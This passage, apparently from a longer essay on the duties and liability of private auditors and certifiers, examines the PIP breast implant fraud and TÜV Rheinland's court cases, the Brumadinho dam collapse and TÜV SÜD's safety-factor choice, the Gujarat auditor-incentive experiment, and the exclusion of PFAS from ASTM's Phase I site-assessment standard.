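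A second rule from the same month changed what some auditors must report. The Food Safety Modernization Act of January 2011 had required the FDA to set up a system for accrediting private auditors of foreign food producers. If an accredited auditor discovers a condition that could cause or contribute to a serious risk to public health, the auditor must immediately notify the FDA and identify the producer. This applies even to consultative audits, which producers order for internal use.

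The danger itself triggers the auditor's duty to report, even if no regulation or checklist covers it. Section 10A, by contrast, applies only to illegal acts and gives the company time to respond before the auditor goes to the regulator. Producers of imported food cannot avoid a report to the FDA by promising to fix the problem.

The auditor still has to recognise a serious risk. Suslow would probably have reported the untreated wash water, but Walzel probably would not have, especially as nobody had recorded a listeria outbreak from whole melons before. Foreign producers can also usually choose an ordinary private audit, which carries no duty to notify the FDA, and those with something to hide have the most reason to choose one. The rule also covers only imports, so it would not require an auditor who found the same wash line in Colorado today to call the FDA.

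## PIP breast implants and the certifier's liability

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, made silicone breast implants. From October 2002 it filled many of them with a cheap industrial silicone gel that was not in the design its German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved. The fraud lasted more than seven years, and TÜV Rheinland vouched for PIP's quality system throughout. The gel clearly broke the rules, unlike the wash water at Jensen Farms, so the courts have argued about how hard a certifier has to look for violations.

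Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, reported that PIP sold nearly a million implants between 2001 and 2010. About 30,000 French women received them, and more than 18,000 had them removed. A news report archived by CIMPLE estimated that 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, mostly in Latin America.

### How PIP deceived its auditors

PIP's approved design used a gel from an American supplier, Nusil. According to the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 299 FS-B* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, criminal investigators found that PIP's purchases from Nusil fell sharply from 2002 and that it bought none in 2004. That year it made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years together. Investigators also found that staff deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the computerised purchasing records but did not forge purchases of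 Nusil gel to fill the gap. Staff hid the unapproved gel itself only when they heard that an audit was coming.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017).

According to Euronews' *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021), the scandal broke after doctors reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. The French medical-device regulator inspected the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found the wrong gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The French health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution because they could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence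 for fraud, and the criminal courts counted TÜV Rheinland among his victims.

### What Directive 93/42/EEC required and what it left open

Like any manufacturer of high-risk medical devices, PIP could not sell its implants in the EU without a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state had designated to certify devices. The manufacturer chose the notified body. Directive 93/42/EEC set the rules, and from September 2003 the EU put breast implants in class III, which had the strictest checks.

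| The notified body had to | The notified body could |
|---|---|
| Audit the quality system and inspect the factory | Make unannounced visits |
| Examine the design dossier | Ask for further tests or proof before approving the design |
| Inspect periodically to make sure the manufacturer applied the approved system | Carry out or order tests during an unannounced visit |
| Suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if the manufacturer no longer met the requirements and did not correct this | Demand any information it needed, where it could justify the request |

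The notified body had to presume that a quality system (a type of management system) was good enough if it followed the relevant technical standards. It could therefore do everything in the left-hand column without cutting open an implant, and TÜV Rheinland never tested PIP's implants. It approved PIP's design dossier in March 2004, less than three weeks after PIP submitted it. The dossier described Nusil gel, but PIP bought none that year.

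The directive covered the harm, since it required devices to be safe and to match the approved design, but it did not require the checks most likely to expose the fraud. Confidentiality would not have been an obstacle to reporting, because the directive required notified bodies to inform the national authority whenever they suspended a certificate or the authority might need to intervene.

### The EU ruling in *Schmitt*

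Elisabeth Schmitt had PIP implants fitted in Germany in December 2008 and removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong gel. A German appeal court rejected her claim. It held that certification was meant to get devices onto the market, not to protect patients, and that letting patients rely on TÜV's contract with PIP would extend TÜV's liability indefinitely. Cardozo raised a similar objection in *Ultramares*. The court also found that TÜV was not at fault, because regular announced visits were enough when nobody suspected anything.

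Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the directive required. The EU court answered in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. Several parties to the case wanted all of these to be purely optional. The court agreed that notified bodies need discretion, but reasoned that their duty to withdraw bad certificates would be "a dead letter" if they were free to do nothing when faced with evidence against a device. They must therefore be alert, and once evidence indicates that a device may not comply, they must take all the steps necessary to establish whether the certificate can stand. The court's adviser, Sharpston (2016), had made the same points about discretion and alertness in *Conclusions de l'avocat général*.

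How much the law requires of an auditor therefore depends on what the auditor finds. On a routine visit, made by appointment, checking a sample of documents is enough if nothing seems odd. If the documents suggest that the factory is using the wrong material, powers that were optional become duties. The Cour de cassation reads *Schmitt* as requiring the certifier, at that point, to examine the devices or the records of raw-material purchases, or to visit unannounced. Under the ISO rules, the manufacturer, as the client, helps decide whether to widen an audit, but it has no say in the wider audit that *Schmitt* requires.

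The court also disagreed with the German appeal court about the purpose of certification, and held that notified bodies' involvement is meant to protect the people who receive the devices. But this did not in itself entitle those people to compensation. The directive did not provide for it, and requiring notified bodies to carry liability insurance did not imply that patients had a right to claim. National law decides whether they can, provided that it treats such claims no worse than similar domestic ones and does not make them practically impossible.

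After *Schmitt*, Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported doubts about whether certifiers still needed to make surprise visits. The court had not said how strong the evidence must be, or whether a certifier is responsible for evidence it could have seen but didn't. The second question matters because the best evidence against PIP was in business records that the certifier had no general duty to read.

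### What counted as a warning sign

The French courts avoided this difficulty by examining what the auditors had done. TÜV Rheinland's auditors told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit, and they had checked PIP's purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009. The records available to them showed no purchases of Nusil gel in 2004. The Cour de cassation accepted in May 2023 that the mismatch between gel and implants was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, since PIP's staff hid the substitute gel only when they had warning. Asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would also have confirmed that PIP was using something else.

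TÜV Rheinland argued that nobody could see the mismatch at a glance. To find it, an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one Nusil gel among many raw materials, separate the relevant implants from PIP's other products, work out how much gel they needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It said this exercise made sense only for someone already suspicious.

That argument works for a small shortfall, such as 10% too little gel, which only a careful calculation would have shown. But at roughly 300 grams each, 20,000 implants need about six tonnes of gel, and PIP had bought none that year after two years of falling purchases. There could have been an innocent explanation, such as a large stock in a warehouse. The auditor only had to ask where the gel was and check the answer, which did not require concluding that PIP was committing fraud.

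The lower courts had pointed to other possible warnings:

- France had suspended PIP's silicone implants in December 2000 and lifted the suspension four months later, after PIP supplied documents.
- The United States had refused to let PIP sell them there in May 2000.
- British authorities had told German ones about ruptures.

TÜV Rheinland replied that nobody had sent it the American decision, that notified bodies did not receive incident reports, and that the rupture rate for PIP's implants between 2002 and 2007 was about 0.04%, in line with other makers' rates. The Cour de cassation did not need to resolve this, because the gel purchases were enough to decide the case. It is therefore unclear whether a cluster of complaints would oblige a certifier to widen its audit if the records showed nothing unusual.

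### The French cases

France's courts have changed their minds about TÜV Rheinland several times. Some of the rulings below concern different groups of women.

| Date | Court | Result for TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable to distributors and patients |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | No fault |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 ruling quashed, retrial in Paris |
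| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | Won against more than 200 women in Sweden |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | At fault |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable only for September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Fault upheld in the Aix case; all the cases sent to Lyon |

After the Toulon ruling, TÜV Rheinland paid provisional damages of €5.8 million to about 1,700 women, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The 2015 reversal would have made the women repay the money, according to Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018). The Cour de cassation prevented that in 2018 because, according to a French government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the appeal court had not considered whether PIP's accounts would have shown that it was buying far too little gel for the implants it sold.

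The February 2021 case was the largest. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) said in a statement about its ruling that it had admitted the claims of 13,456 women and found another 6,205 inadmissible. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported an award of €3,000 each, or about €40 million in total. €3,000 was a small sum for a woman who had needed surgery. In early 2023 the same court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, an average of €16,555, according to their lawyers' statement in The Star's *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

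In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in the large Aix case, making it final, but quashed the award. The Aix court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants certified from April 2001, although its own findings put the start of the fraud in late 2002 and said the auditors should have spotted the mismatch at their visit of 24 to 26 November 2004. Women who received their implants before that visit will presumably struggle to recover anything from the certifier. The Paris court had instead started the certifier's duty too late. *Arrêt n° 301 FS-B* (2023) held that it could not choose September 2006 when the missing gel had been visible in the accounts before then.

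The Lyon appeal court still had to decide which women the certifier's failure had harmed and what it owed them. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) pointed out that Lyon's rulings could also be appealed. Two Cour de cassation rulings followed in January and June 2024. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, cites them for the principle that a certifier's liability depends on circumstances that could have enabled it to detect the defect.

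In its annual report for 2025, TÜV Rheinland (2026) set aside an additional €216.0 million for pending court cases and recorded claims on its insurers for the same amount. The provision may cover other disputes as well as PIP. If all 13,456 women in the Aix case received the €16,555 average, the total would be about €223 million. This is close to the provision, but that may be a coincidence.

### Why German courts decided differently

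Schmitt lost her case at the Federal Court of Justice in June 2017. By November 2023 courts had dismissed the last German claim. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour, and others in Belgium, Italy and Spain. This is the company's own tally, but the outcomes did differ from those in France.

The explanation is partly legal. Under a general rule of French law, anyone whose fault causes damage must repair it, so a patient who proves that the certifier's fault harmed her does not also have to show that it owed a duty to her in particular. A German patient must show either that the certifier's contract protects her or that the certifier broke a rule meant to protect people like her. English and American courts similarly ask whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, as in *Caparo* and in the suits against the auditors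 of Jensen Farms.

This difference narrowed in February 2020, when the Federal Court of Justice accepted, in a case brought by a health insurer, that the German rules implementing the directive protect patients. A careless notified body can therefore be liable to them in Germany too, at least in principle.

The courts worked from different facts when deciding fault. The German courts told the EU court that TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records. On that account, its auditors had seen no warning sign, and *Schmitt* required nothing more of them. The French courts had the criminal file, which included the auditors' own statements that they had checked the purchasing department. Under the same EU rule, the certifier could therefore be negligent in Aix but blameless in Cologne. This result is uncomfortable because the auditors were cleared on the account in which they had checked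 less.

### Should certifiers pay?

The simplest argument for liability is that somebody has to compensate the women and PIP cannot. It was bankrupt, and the women's lawyers sought at least €50 million from TÜV Rheinland, as Fox Business' *French court says German company does not have to compensate women* reported. The certifier has insurance because the law requires it, and it can spread the cost of a rare disaster across thousands of clients, which a woman with a ruptured implant can't do.

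Liability should also make certifiers more careful. The manufacturer pays the notified body and may prefer one that asks few questions, but the risk of a large damages claim gives the certifier a financial reason to ask more. Prescrire, a French medical journal, argued in 2023 that judges are fundamental to holding manufacturers and notified bodies to their responsibilities, partly because regulatory reforms take years to have an effect.

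TÜV Rheinland maintains that PIP deceived it and everyone else, including the French authorities, and that a private company cannot investigate like the police. Pogust Goodhead's *Breast Implant Victims Receive Positive Judgment After 10-Year Battle* reports TÜV Rheinland's statement that tracking down fraud was not its role. The possible damages also far exceed an audit fee. If each of 400,000 women received €16,555, the total would be about €6.6 billion, more than twice TÜV Rheinland's revenue in 2025 and over seven times its equity. Courts have excluded many claimants and most women never sued, but an insurer must consider the worst case.

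Critics of certifier liability expect three side effects: audits that protect the auditor more than the patient, higher prices, and certifiers giving up medical devices. As an invented example, suppose a certifier has 1,000 clients and could check each one's purchases against its output for €5,000 a year, or €5 million in total. If a fraud on PIP's scale causes €200 million in damages and happens to one of its clients every 20 years, the expected loss is €10 million a year, so the checks pay for themselves if they would catch at least half of such frauds. Checking only the one or two materials that patient safety depends on would cost much less. But if the certifier copied every invoice just to have evidence for a court, clients would pay more and patients would be no safer. The cost would be hardest on small manufacturers, because an extra day of auditing costs about the same whether a company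 sells 500 devices or 500,000.

The French approach may also lead certifiers to tell their auditors to open fewer records, since it makes certifiers liable for anomalies in the records that auditors do open. The courts limited this risk by relying on the auditors' evidence that checking supplies was a normal part of the job, so a certifier that stopped checking would have to explain why. A written rule requiring the check is a more reliable remedy.

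### The Medical Device Regulation

The EU has since adopted such a rule. In 2013 the European Commission issued a recommendation on unannounced audits because notified bodies were interpreting the directive differently, according to the text hosted by the legal database Lexaris. That recommendation was not binding, but the Medical Device Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, is. It replaced the directive and has applied since May 2021.

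Under the regulation, a notified body must audit a manufacturer's quality system at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. It must not reveal its plan for the unannounced visits, and during each one it must test a sample of the devices or a sample from the production line. For class III devices, it must also test the approved materials essential to the device and, where appropriate, check that the quantities of these materials the manufacturer bought or made match the number of finished devices.

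This last check, comparing gel with implants, would have caught PIP in 2004, and an auditor no longer needs a suspicion to make it. Five years is a long gap between surprise visits, but PIP's fraud lasted almost seven and a half years, so the company would have had at least one during that time. *Schmitt*'s reasoning about alertness still matters because future frauds may not show up in purchasing records.

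The regulation also requires notified bodies to enter in an EU database every certificate they suspend, restrict, withdraw or refuse, so a manufacturer that fails with one certifier will find it harder to start afresh with another. Notified bodies can also see reports of serious incidents involving devices they certified, which addresses TÜV Rheinland's complaint that nobody sent it the reports of ruptures. The Commission has been introducing the database in stages. The regulation leaves national law to determine when patients can claim compensation from a notified body.

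The shortage of certifiers under the new regime is weak evidence that liability drives them away. In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for moving older devices to the new rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, partly because notified bodies could not process them all in time. But every notified body had to apply for designation again under stricter criteria, and a huge number of older devices needed new certificates at once. These changes would have caused a shortage even if no patient had sued.

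TÜV Rheinland still certifies medical devices, though it has more reason to stop than any other firm. Its total revenue grew by 9.7% in 2025, and its medical business had the highest profit margin in its products division. It is a large company, and its insurers are expected to cover the €216 million. A small certifier that could not buy such insurance might have stopped.

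## The Brumadinho dam and a missing safety threshold

In June and September 2018, the Brazilian unit of TÜV SÜD declared that Dam I, a mining dam that the company Vale owned near the town of Brumadinho, was stable. TÜV SÜD is a German testing and certification company, separate from the TÜV Rheinland that certified PIP. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn babies.

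The auditors calculated that in one important condition the dam was only about 9% stronger than it had to be to stay up. The Brazilian norm set no minimum for that condition, so they chose one themselves, and the dam passed.

### How a dam can turn to liquid

Tailings are the finely ground waste left when a mine extracts metal from ore, usually mixed with water. Vale and the mine's earlier owners stored the tailings behind a wall they raised ten times over 37 years. They used the upstream method, in which each new section of wall rests partly on tailings already in the reservoir. This method is cheap, but it makes the wall's stability depend on the strength of wet tailings.

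Loose, wet tailings can fail by liquefaction. The grains normally carry the weight above them by pressing against one another. If something disturbs them, they tend to settle closer together and squeeze the water between them. Engineers call the condition drained if the water can escape in time, because the grains then go on carrying the load. In the undrained condition, the water takes over the load, the grains no longer press firmly against one another, and the whole mass can flow.

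Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019), in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*, concluded that this happened to Dam I. The slope collapsed in less than ten seconds, and about three-quarters of the stored tailings, 9.7 million cubic metres, poured out in under five minutes. The panel blamed a steep slope, poor drainage, a high water level, and heavy tailings that were stiff but brittle.

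Radar and other instruments had found no significant movement in the dam before it collapsed, and drone footage from a week earlier showed no sign of distress. A crack or bulge would have been visible only in the last ten seconds, so the stability calculation was the best warning available.

Investigators disagree about what triggered the collapse. The panel, which Vale's lawyers had hired, attributed it to slow internal deformation combined with heavy rain and, based on computer simulations, ruled out the drilling under way on the dam that day. Brazil's Federal Police concluded in 2021 that the drilling was the cause. On either account the dam had very little strength to spare, and the panel called it "marginally stable".

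### What a factor of safety of 1.09 means

Engineers express that spare strength as a factor of safety, which is the strength resisting a collapse divided by the load driving it. If gravity pushes a slope downhill with 100 units of force and the material can resist 150, the factor is 1.5, and the slope fails once the material loses a third of its strength. If the material can resist only 109, the factor is 1.09 and a loss of about 8% is enough.

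A slope with a factor of safety below 1 should already be moving. Engineers want a margin above 1 because they estimate both the strength and the load from limited samples and instruments. If the strength of 109 in the example is a 10% overestimate, the true strength is about 99, which is less than the load, and the slope fails.

The estimates for Dam I were poor. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) reports that the undrained factor was 1.09 and that the analysis depended on unreliable readings of water pressure inside the dam. None of the inclinometers, which measure tilting and internal movement, had been installed correctly. There was also no seismological analysis or study of the foundation, so the auditors had no information about what might set off liquefaction.

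It was also already known that the tailings could liquefy. *Corrego Feijao Thesis Summary* (Emerman, 2019) describes an earlier thesis on the same dam, which found that the tailings generally tended to contract under shear, making them prone to liquefaction.

### A norm that left the number to the engineer

The relevant Brazilian norm was NBR 13028, which the country's standards association, ABNT, had revised in 2017. It required a safety factor of at least 1.5 for a dam in normal operation under drained conditions, and Dam I met that. For undrained conditions the norm gave no figure, and the engineer was to set the minimum according to good engineering practice.

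TÜV SÜD's consultants used a safety threshold of 1.05. They based it on a 2015 paper by Leshchinsky and Ambauen that compared methods of calculating slope stability. Good methods give answers within a few per cent of one another, so a result more than 5% above the point of failure should not be due to the choice of method.

This is a sensible allowance for errors in the calculation, but it doesn't cover errors in the inputs. If the water pressure inside the dam is higher than the instruments show, every method will overstate the dam's strength, even if the methods all agree. The readings from Dam I were so bad that there was a case for a larger margin than usual, but the consultants chose a much smaller one.

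Potamos, a Brazilian engineering firm, had already faced the same decision. It worked on the dam for Vale in 2017, calculated an undrained safety factor of about 1.06, and would not accept less than 1.3. An accident report by the Brazilian government's labour inspectors goes through older analyses by two other firms, then those by Potamos and TÜV SÜD.

| Minimum undrained factor | Who used it | Loss of strength that causes failure at that factor | Dam I, at 1.09 |
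|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | NBR 13028 (2017) | – | The engineer decides |
| 1.05 | TÜV SÜD | 5% | Passes |
| 1.3 | Potamos | 23% | Fails |

The two firms' results, 1.06 and 1.09, are practically the same, given how uncertain the data were. The firms disagreed about how much safety margin people living and working below a dam should have. That is partly a moral judgement, and more measurement would not have settled it.

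Potamos' threshold was challenged. In slides presented to the parliamentary inquiry, Professor Schnaid, a Vale consultant, quoted a Potamos consultant's testimony that Schnaid had proposed another way to interpret the factor of safety. The slides, published by Brazil's lower house, the Câmara dos Deputados, date Schnaid's contract with Vale to 28 September 2018, by which time TÜV SÜD had completed the main safety review.

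### Did the auditors break the norm?

TÜV SÜD has an arguable defence. A safety threshold of 1.3 was common advice, but NBR 13028 did not contain it. The norm left the choice to engineers' judgement, and TÜV SÜD's engineers used theirs, cited a source and recorded the result. An auditor who fails a client for not meeting a number that appears in no standard will face the complaint that PrimusLabs' president made about farms, that auditors have no business inventing requirements.

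The norm gave no number, but it did have a requirement here, because it referred the engineer to good practice. A consultant who chose 1.3 as the threshold would have been applying the norm rather than adding to it, and would have had good grounds for refusing to sign. As with the invented warehouse racks, the auditor had to decide what the wording meant, and so can't say that the standard-setter approved the margin.

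The auditors' correspondence also weakens the defence. In May 2018 one of TÜV SÜD's engineers emailed colleagues that the dam looked likely to fall short of the minimum undrained factor, which he gave as 1.3, and that strictly speaking they could not sign the declaration. If he really thought in May that the minimum was 1.3, something other than engineering has to explain why 1.05 was enough in June. He might have come across the 2015 paper in between and found it convincing, but it was weak grounds for changing his mind about a dam above an occupied mine.

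### What Vale learned and what the regulator learned

In its report to Vale, which Reuters reviewed (Insurance Journal, 2019), TÜV SÜD stated that the dam met the minimum legal requirements for stability but also flagged several concerns. The report included pictures of cracks in the drainage channels and recommended improvements, including a monitoring system that could detect tiny movements in the soil.

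The declaration of stability submitted to the mining regulator stated only that the dam was stable. The 1.09 factor of safety was in the technical report behind it. An official with hundreds of dams to supervise would naturally spend time on the ones whose auditors had refused to sign. In the cantaloupe case, the buyer similarly looked at the 96% score and not at the sentence about untreated water in the report.

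Engineers also had options besides signing or refusing to sign. Vale's canteen and offices stood directly below the dam, and the collapse came at 12:28, when many people were at lunch. An engineer who believed that 1.05 was enough could still have told Vale in writing to move the canteen. That advice needed no agreement on a threshold and would not have stopped the mine. It would have cost Vale very little, and I think less than any other useful warning.

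Vale had its own duty to tell the regulator what it knew. The federal government fined the company over its conduct before the collapse, and Brasil de Fato reports two of the grounds. One was that Vale did not tell the authorities about an incident it considered serious, which happened in June 2018 while it was installing deep drains in the dam. The other was that it issued a stability declaration although the measured factor of safety was below recommended practice. Vale challenged the fine in court, arguing that the law covered corruption, not conduct of this kind.

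### Pressure to sign

In a May 2018 email, the engineer wrote that without a declaration, the mine would have to stop all activity immediately. He also predicted that Vale would corner the consultants, as it always did, and ask whether they were going to sign or not.

After the collapse he told the police that a Vale manager had asked almost exactly that at a meeting. He took the question as pressure, believing TÜV SÜD might lose its contract if it refused. He faces homicide charges and has an obvious reason to share the blame, so this statement is weaker evidence than the email, which he wrote before the collapse.

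Potamos' experience made the threat believable. According to state prosecutors, Vale dropped Potamos from the work on the declaration because it insisted on a minimum of 1.3, and hired TÜV SÜD instead. If that is right, TÜV SÜD's staff had seen what happened to a consultant who refused, and Vale didn't need to threaten anybody. A client that can replace its auditor gets the most lenient reading, even if each auditor is sincere. If ten firms would honestly choose minimums between 1.05 and 1.4, a client that keeps asking will end up with the firm at 1.05.

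This selection effect is stronger when the standard sets no numerical threshold. A factory that emits twice the legal limit needs an auditor who will lie, whereas Vale needed only one with an unusually lenient view of good practice.

The German parent company's role is also disputed. The claimants in a Munich civil case say that the Brazilian employees had doubts and gave a presentation to a German engineer, and that the decision to certify followed immediately. In *Unfall*, Knauth (2026) reported this account from their lawyer, as well as testimony from the first engineer to appear as a witness that the Brazilian staff regarded the German engineer as something like a superior. No court has yet decided whether any of this made the parent company responsible.

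TÜV SÜD denies liability. In a statement quoted by Gilberto Costa (2026) in *Brumadinho tragedy case heads to court after seven years*, it says that the declarations were legitimate and complied with the law and technical standards, and that the dam was stable when it issued them. TÜV SÜD had earlier said that the declaration described the dam's condition when it sent the document to Vale.

The dam did stand for another four months, so the claim about timing is true in a narrow sense. But a declaration of stability is useful only if it covers the next few months, and in this part of Brazil those months include a rainy season that starts around October every year. The panel counted the heavy rain of late 2018 as part of the trigger. That rain was more intense than in the previous few years, but the total was lower than in 2008 to 2011, so it could have been foreseen.

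### The criminal case in Brazil

Minas Gerais state prosecutors (MPMG) charged 16 people and both companies in January 2020, after the parliamentary inquiry had asked for charges against 22 people. The prosecutors' later appeal, the *Recurso Extraordinário*, lists the accusations as 270 aggravated homicides and environmental crimes.

That appeal was about which courts should hear the case, a question that took years to settle. The Superior Court of Justice sent the case to the federal courts in 2021, state prosecutors fought the transfer, and the Supreme Court made the final decision in December 2022, according to The Brazilian Report. The case then had to start again.

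Hearings began on 23 February 2026, as the federal court TRF6 (2026) announced. Two rulings from the Superior Court of Justice have since gone against the defendants:

- On 7 April it restored the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, which a lower court had dismissed in 2024 for lack of evidence that he was involved. Agência Brasil (2026) reported that the judges were divided.
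- In June it refused to end the prosecution of four engineers. Three were from TÜV SÜD and one from Vale, according to Mariana Costa (2026) in *Brumadinho*. Carneiro (2026), in *Tragédia de Brumadinho*, reported that the hearings could continue.

Almost eight years after the collapse, no court has convicted anyone over it. According to the court's schedule, TRF6's *Testemunhas agosto de 2026 à setembro de 2027* (2026), the judge is due to question 15 people and representatives of both companies between June and September 2027. The judge may then send the case to a jury. The schedule lists the chair of the expert panel as a witness for one of the Vale defendants.

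Intentional homicide is a severe charge for auditors who chose a low threshold. Continental Vending's accountants also lost the argument that no rule had required them to do more, but their crime was deceiving investors. A Brazilian jury would have to decide whether engineers who certified a dam with a safety factor of 1.09 accepted the risk that it would kill people. The email about 1.3 would probably matter more to the jury than anything in NBR 13028.

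### The cases in Munich

About 1,500 relatives, survivors and other claimants, including local municipalities, are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for roughly €600 million. Parents, children and partners of the dead are claiming around €680,000 each, according to Pogust Goodhead, a law firm on the claimants' side (*Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich*, 2026). The case has been before the court since 2019.

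The German judges must apply Brazilian law because the harm occurred in Brazil, so the result will not settle how German law treats careless certifiers, which was the issue in the PIP cases. The judges spent much of three days in May 2026 hearing an expert explain Brazilian law. The court scheduled three engineers to testify on 2, 3 and 10 December 2026 and also plans to hear a technical expert.

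The claimants argue that a refusal to certify would have led to evacuations and kept people out of the mine. This is plausible, since the engineer believed the mine would have had to stop. TÜV SÜD could answer that Vale would have found another firm to certify the dam. That might be true, given the evidence about Potamos, but it is an unattractive argument for a firm whose business is giving assurance.

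Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager on suspicion of negligent homicide since 2019 and have not decided whether to bring charges. ECCHR, a human-rights organisation that supported the original complaint, warns in its statement *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* that the time limit for prosecution expires in January 2029.

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

It is hard to tell from one disaster how much it matters that the auditee pays the auditor, because TÜV SÜD's engineers might have chosen a safety factor of 1.05 without any pressure. The best evidence comes from a large experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

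Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who measured emissions and sent a report to the state regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories for two years. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the others, the regulator changed several things at once:

- It assigned each auditor to a factory at random.
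- It paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so that the factory had no control over the money.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of factories soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also ran back-checks at factories under the old system to test the honesty of ordinary audits. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just under the legal limit, which is hard to explain by faulty equipment.

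Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the limit. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

This is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report, because factories were randomly assigned to the new system. The regulator introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell which of them caused the effect. Central payment might achieve little without back-checks, and the accuracy bonus may explain part of the second year's results.

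The experiment tested whether auditors would truthfully report levels of pollutants that had legal limits, not whether they would mention a chemical that wasn't on the list. The results are therefore relevant to the pressure at Brumadinho but not to the missing threshold, and they don't show that an independently paid auditor will report a danger that the standard doesn't cover.

Central payment and random assignment are the parts of the Gujarat reform that would probably have helped most at Dam I, because Potamos could have insisted on a safety factor of 1.3 without losing the job. But random assignment could also have sent the dam to a firm that honestly preferred 1.05, and the pool of firms would have been small because few can do this kind of analysis.

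Back-checks would have done almost nothing to catch the problem, because a second engineer repeating the calculation would have got a factor of safety close to 1.09 and recorded that TÜV SÜD had reported it accurately. The checker would have needed a minimum to compare it with. Brazil's mining regulator set one in 2019, after the collapse, requiring an undrained factor of safety of at least 1.3.

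## PFAS pollution in property assessments before the standard included it

The gap in the American standard for checking land for pollution was known in advance and announced, whereas Brazil's regulator set a minimum safety factor only after a dam had collapsed. From November 2021 to July 2024, consultants who followed the current edition did not have to look for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, but clients could pay to have them included.

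Manufacturers have used PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) since the 1940s in products such as carpets, food packaging and firefighting foam. The two best-known, PFOA and PFOS, hardly break down, spread through soil and groundwater, and stay in the human body for years. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) links them to cancer, liver damage, weaker immunity and harm to unborn children in *Designation of Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS) as CERCLA Hazardous Substances* (2024).

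### What a buyer gets from a Phase I assessment

Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA, or Superfund), the current owner of polluted land may have to pay for the clean-up even if somebody else polluted it. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2024), a buyer may avoid this liability by making "all appropriate inquiries" before the purchase. These include an adequate Phase I environmental site assessment, in which a consultant visits the site, reads historical and regulatory records, interviews people and writes a report. Slides from the Maryland Department of Planning (2022) describe the methods as non-intrusive, so the consultant does not drill or test the water.

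Consultants usually follow *Standard Practice for Environmental Site Assessments* (E1527-21, 2021), published by the private standards body ASTM International. The trade magazine Building Design+Construction (2021) predicted that the new edition would affect about 250,000 commercial property deals a year.

The consultant's main task is to identify "recognized environmental conditions". One exists if hazardous substances or petroleum products

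- are present at the property because of a release to the environment
- are likely to be present because of a release or a likely release
- are present in conditions that pose a material threat of a future release.

Something is "likely" if a reasonable observer would expect or believe it, given the consultant's reasoning, experience or evidence, even if it has not been proved. Releases too small to threaten health or concern a regulator do not count.

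A finding of pollution affects buyers differently depending on the defence they use. ASTM explains that the innocent landowner defence fails if the inquiries reveal the contamination. A bona fide prospective purchaser can generally know about the contamination and still be protected, but must meet other conditions, such as taking reasonable steps to prevent further releases. Anyone buying an old factory will probably need the second defence.

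ASTM distinguishes a Phase I from an environmental compliance audit, which checks whether a working facility obeys environmental law. But like an auditor, the Phase I consultant works from a written standard and may see dangers it doesn't cover. The client is often the buyer, not the company that runs the site. A buyer has good reason to want bad news before paying, so the consultant faces little of the pressure that TÜV SÜD's engineers faced at Brumadinho.

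### How ASTM left PFAS out of the scope

ASTM uses CERCLA's definition of a hazardous substance, which mostly refers to lists made under other federal laws. None of those lists included PFAS in 2021. The omission from the standard was deliberate. *Proposed Changes to ASTM Standard for Phase I Environmental Site Assessments* (Trimbach, 2021) describes a task force of consultants, lenders, lawyers and others who had spent almost two years revising the standard to account for PFAS.

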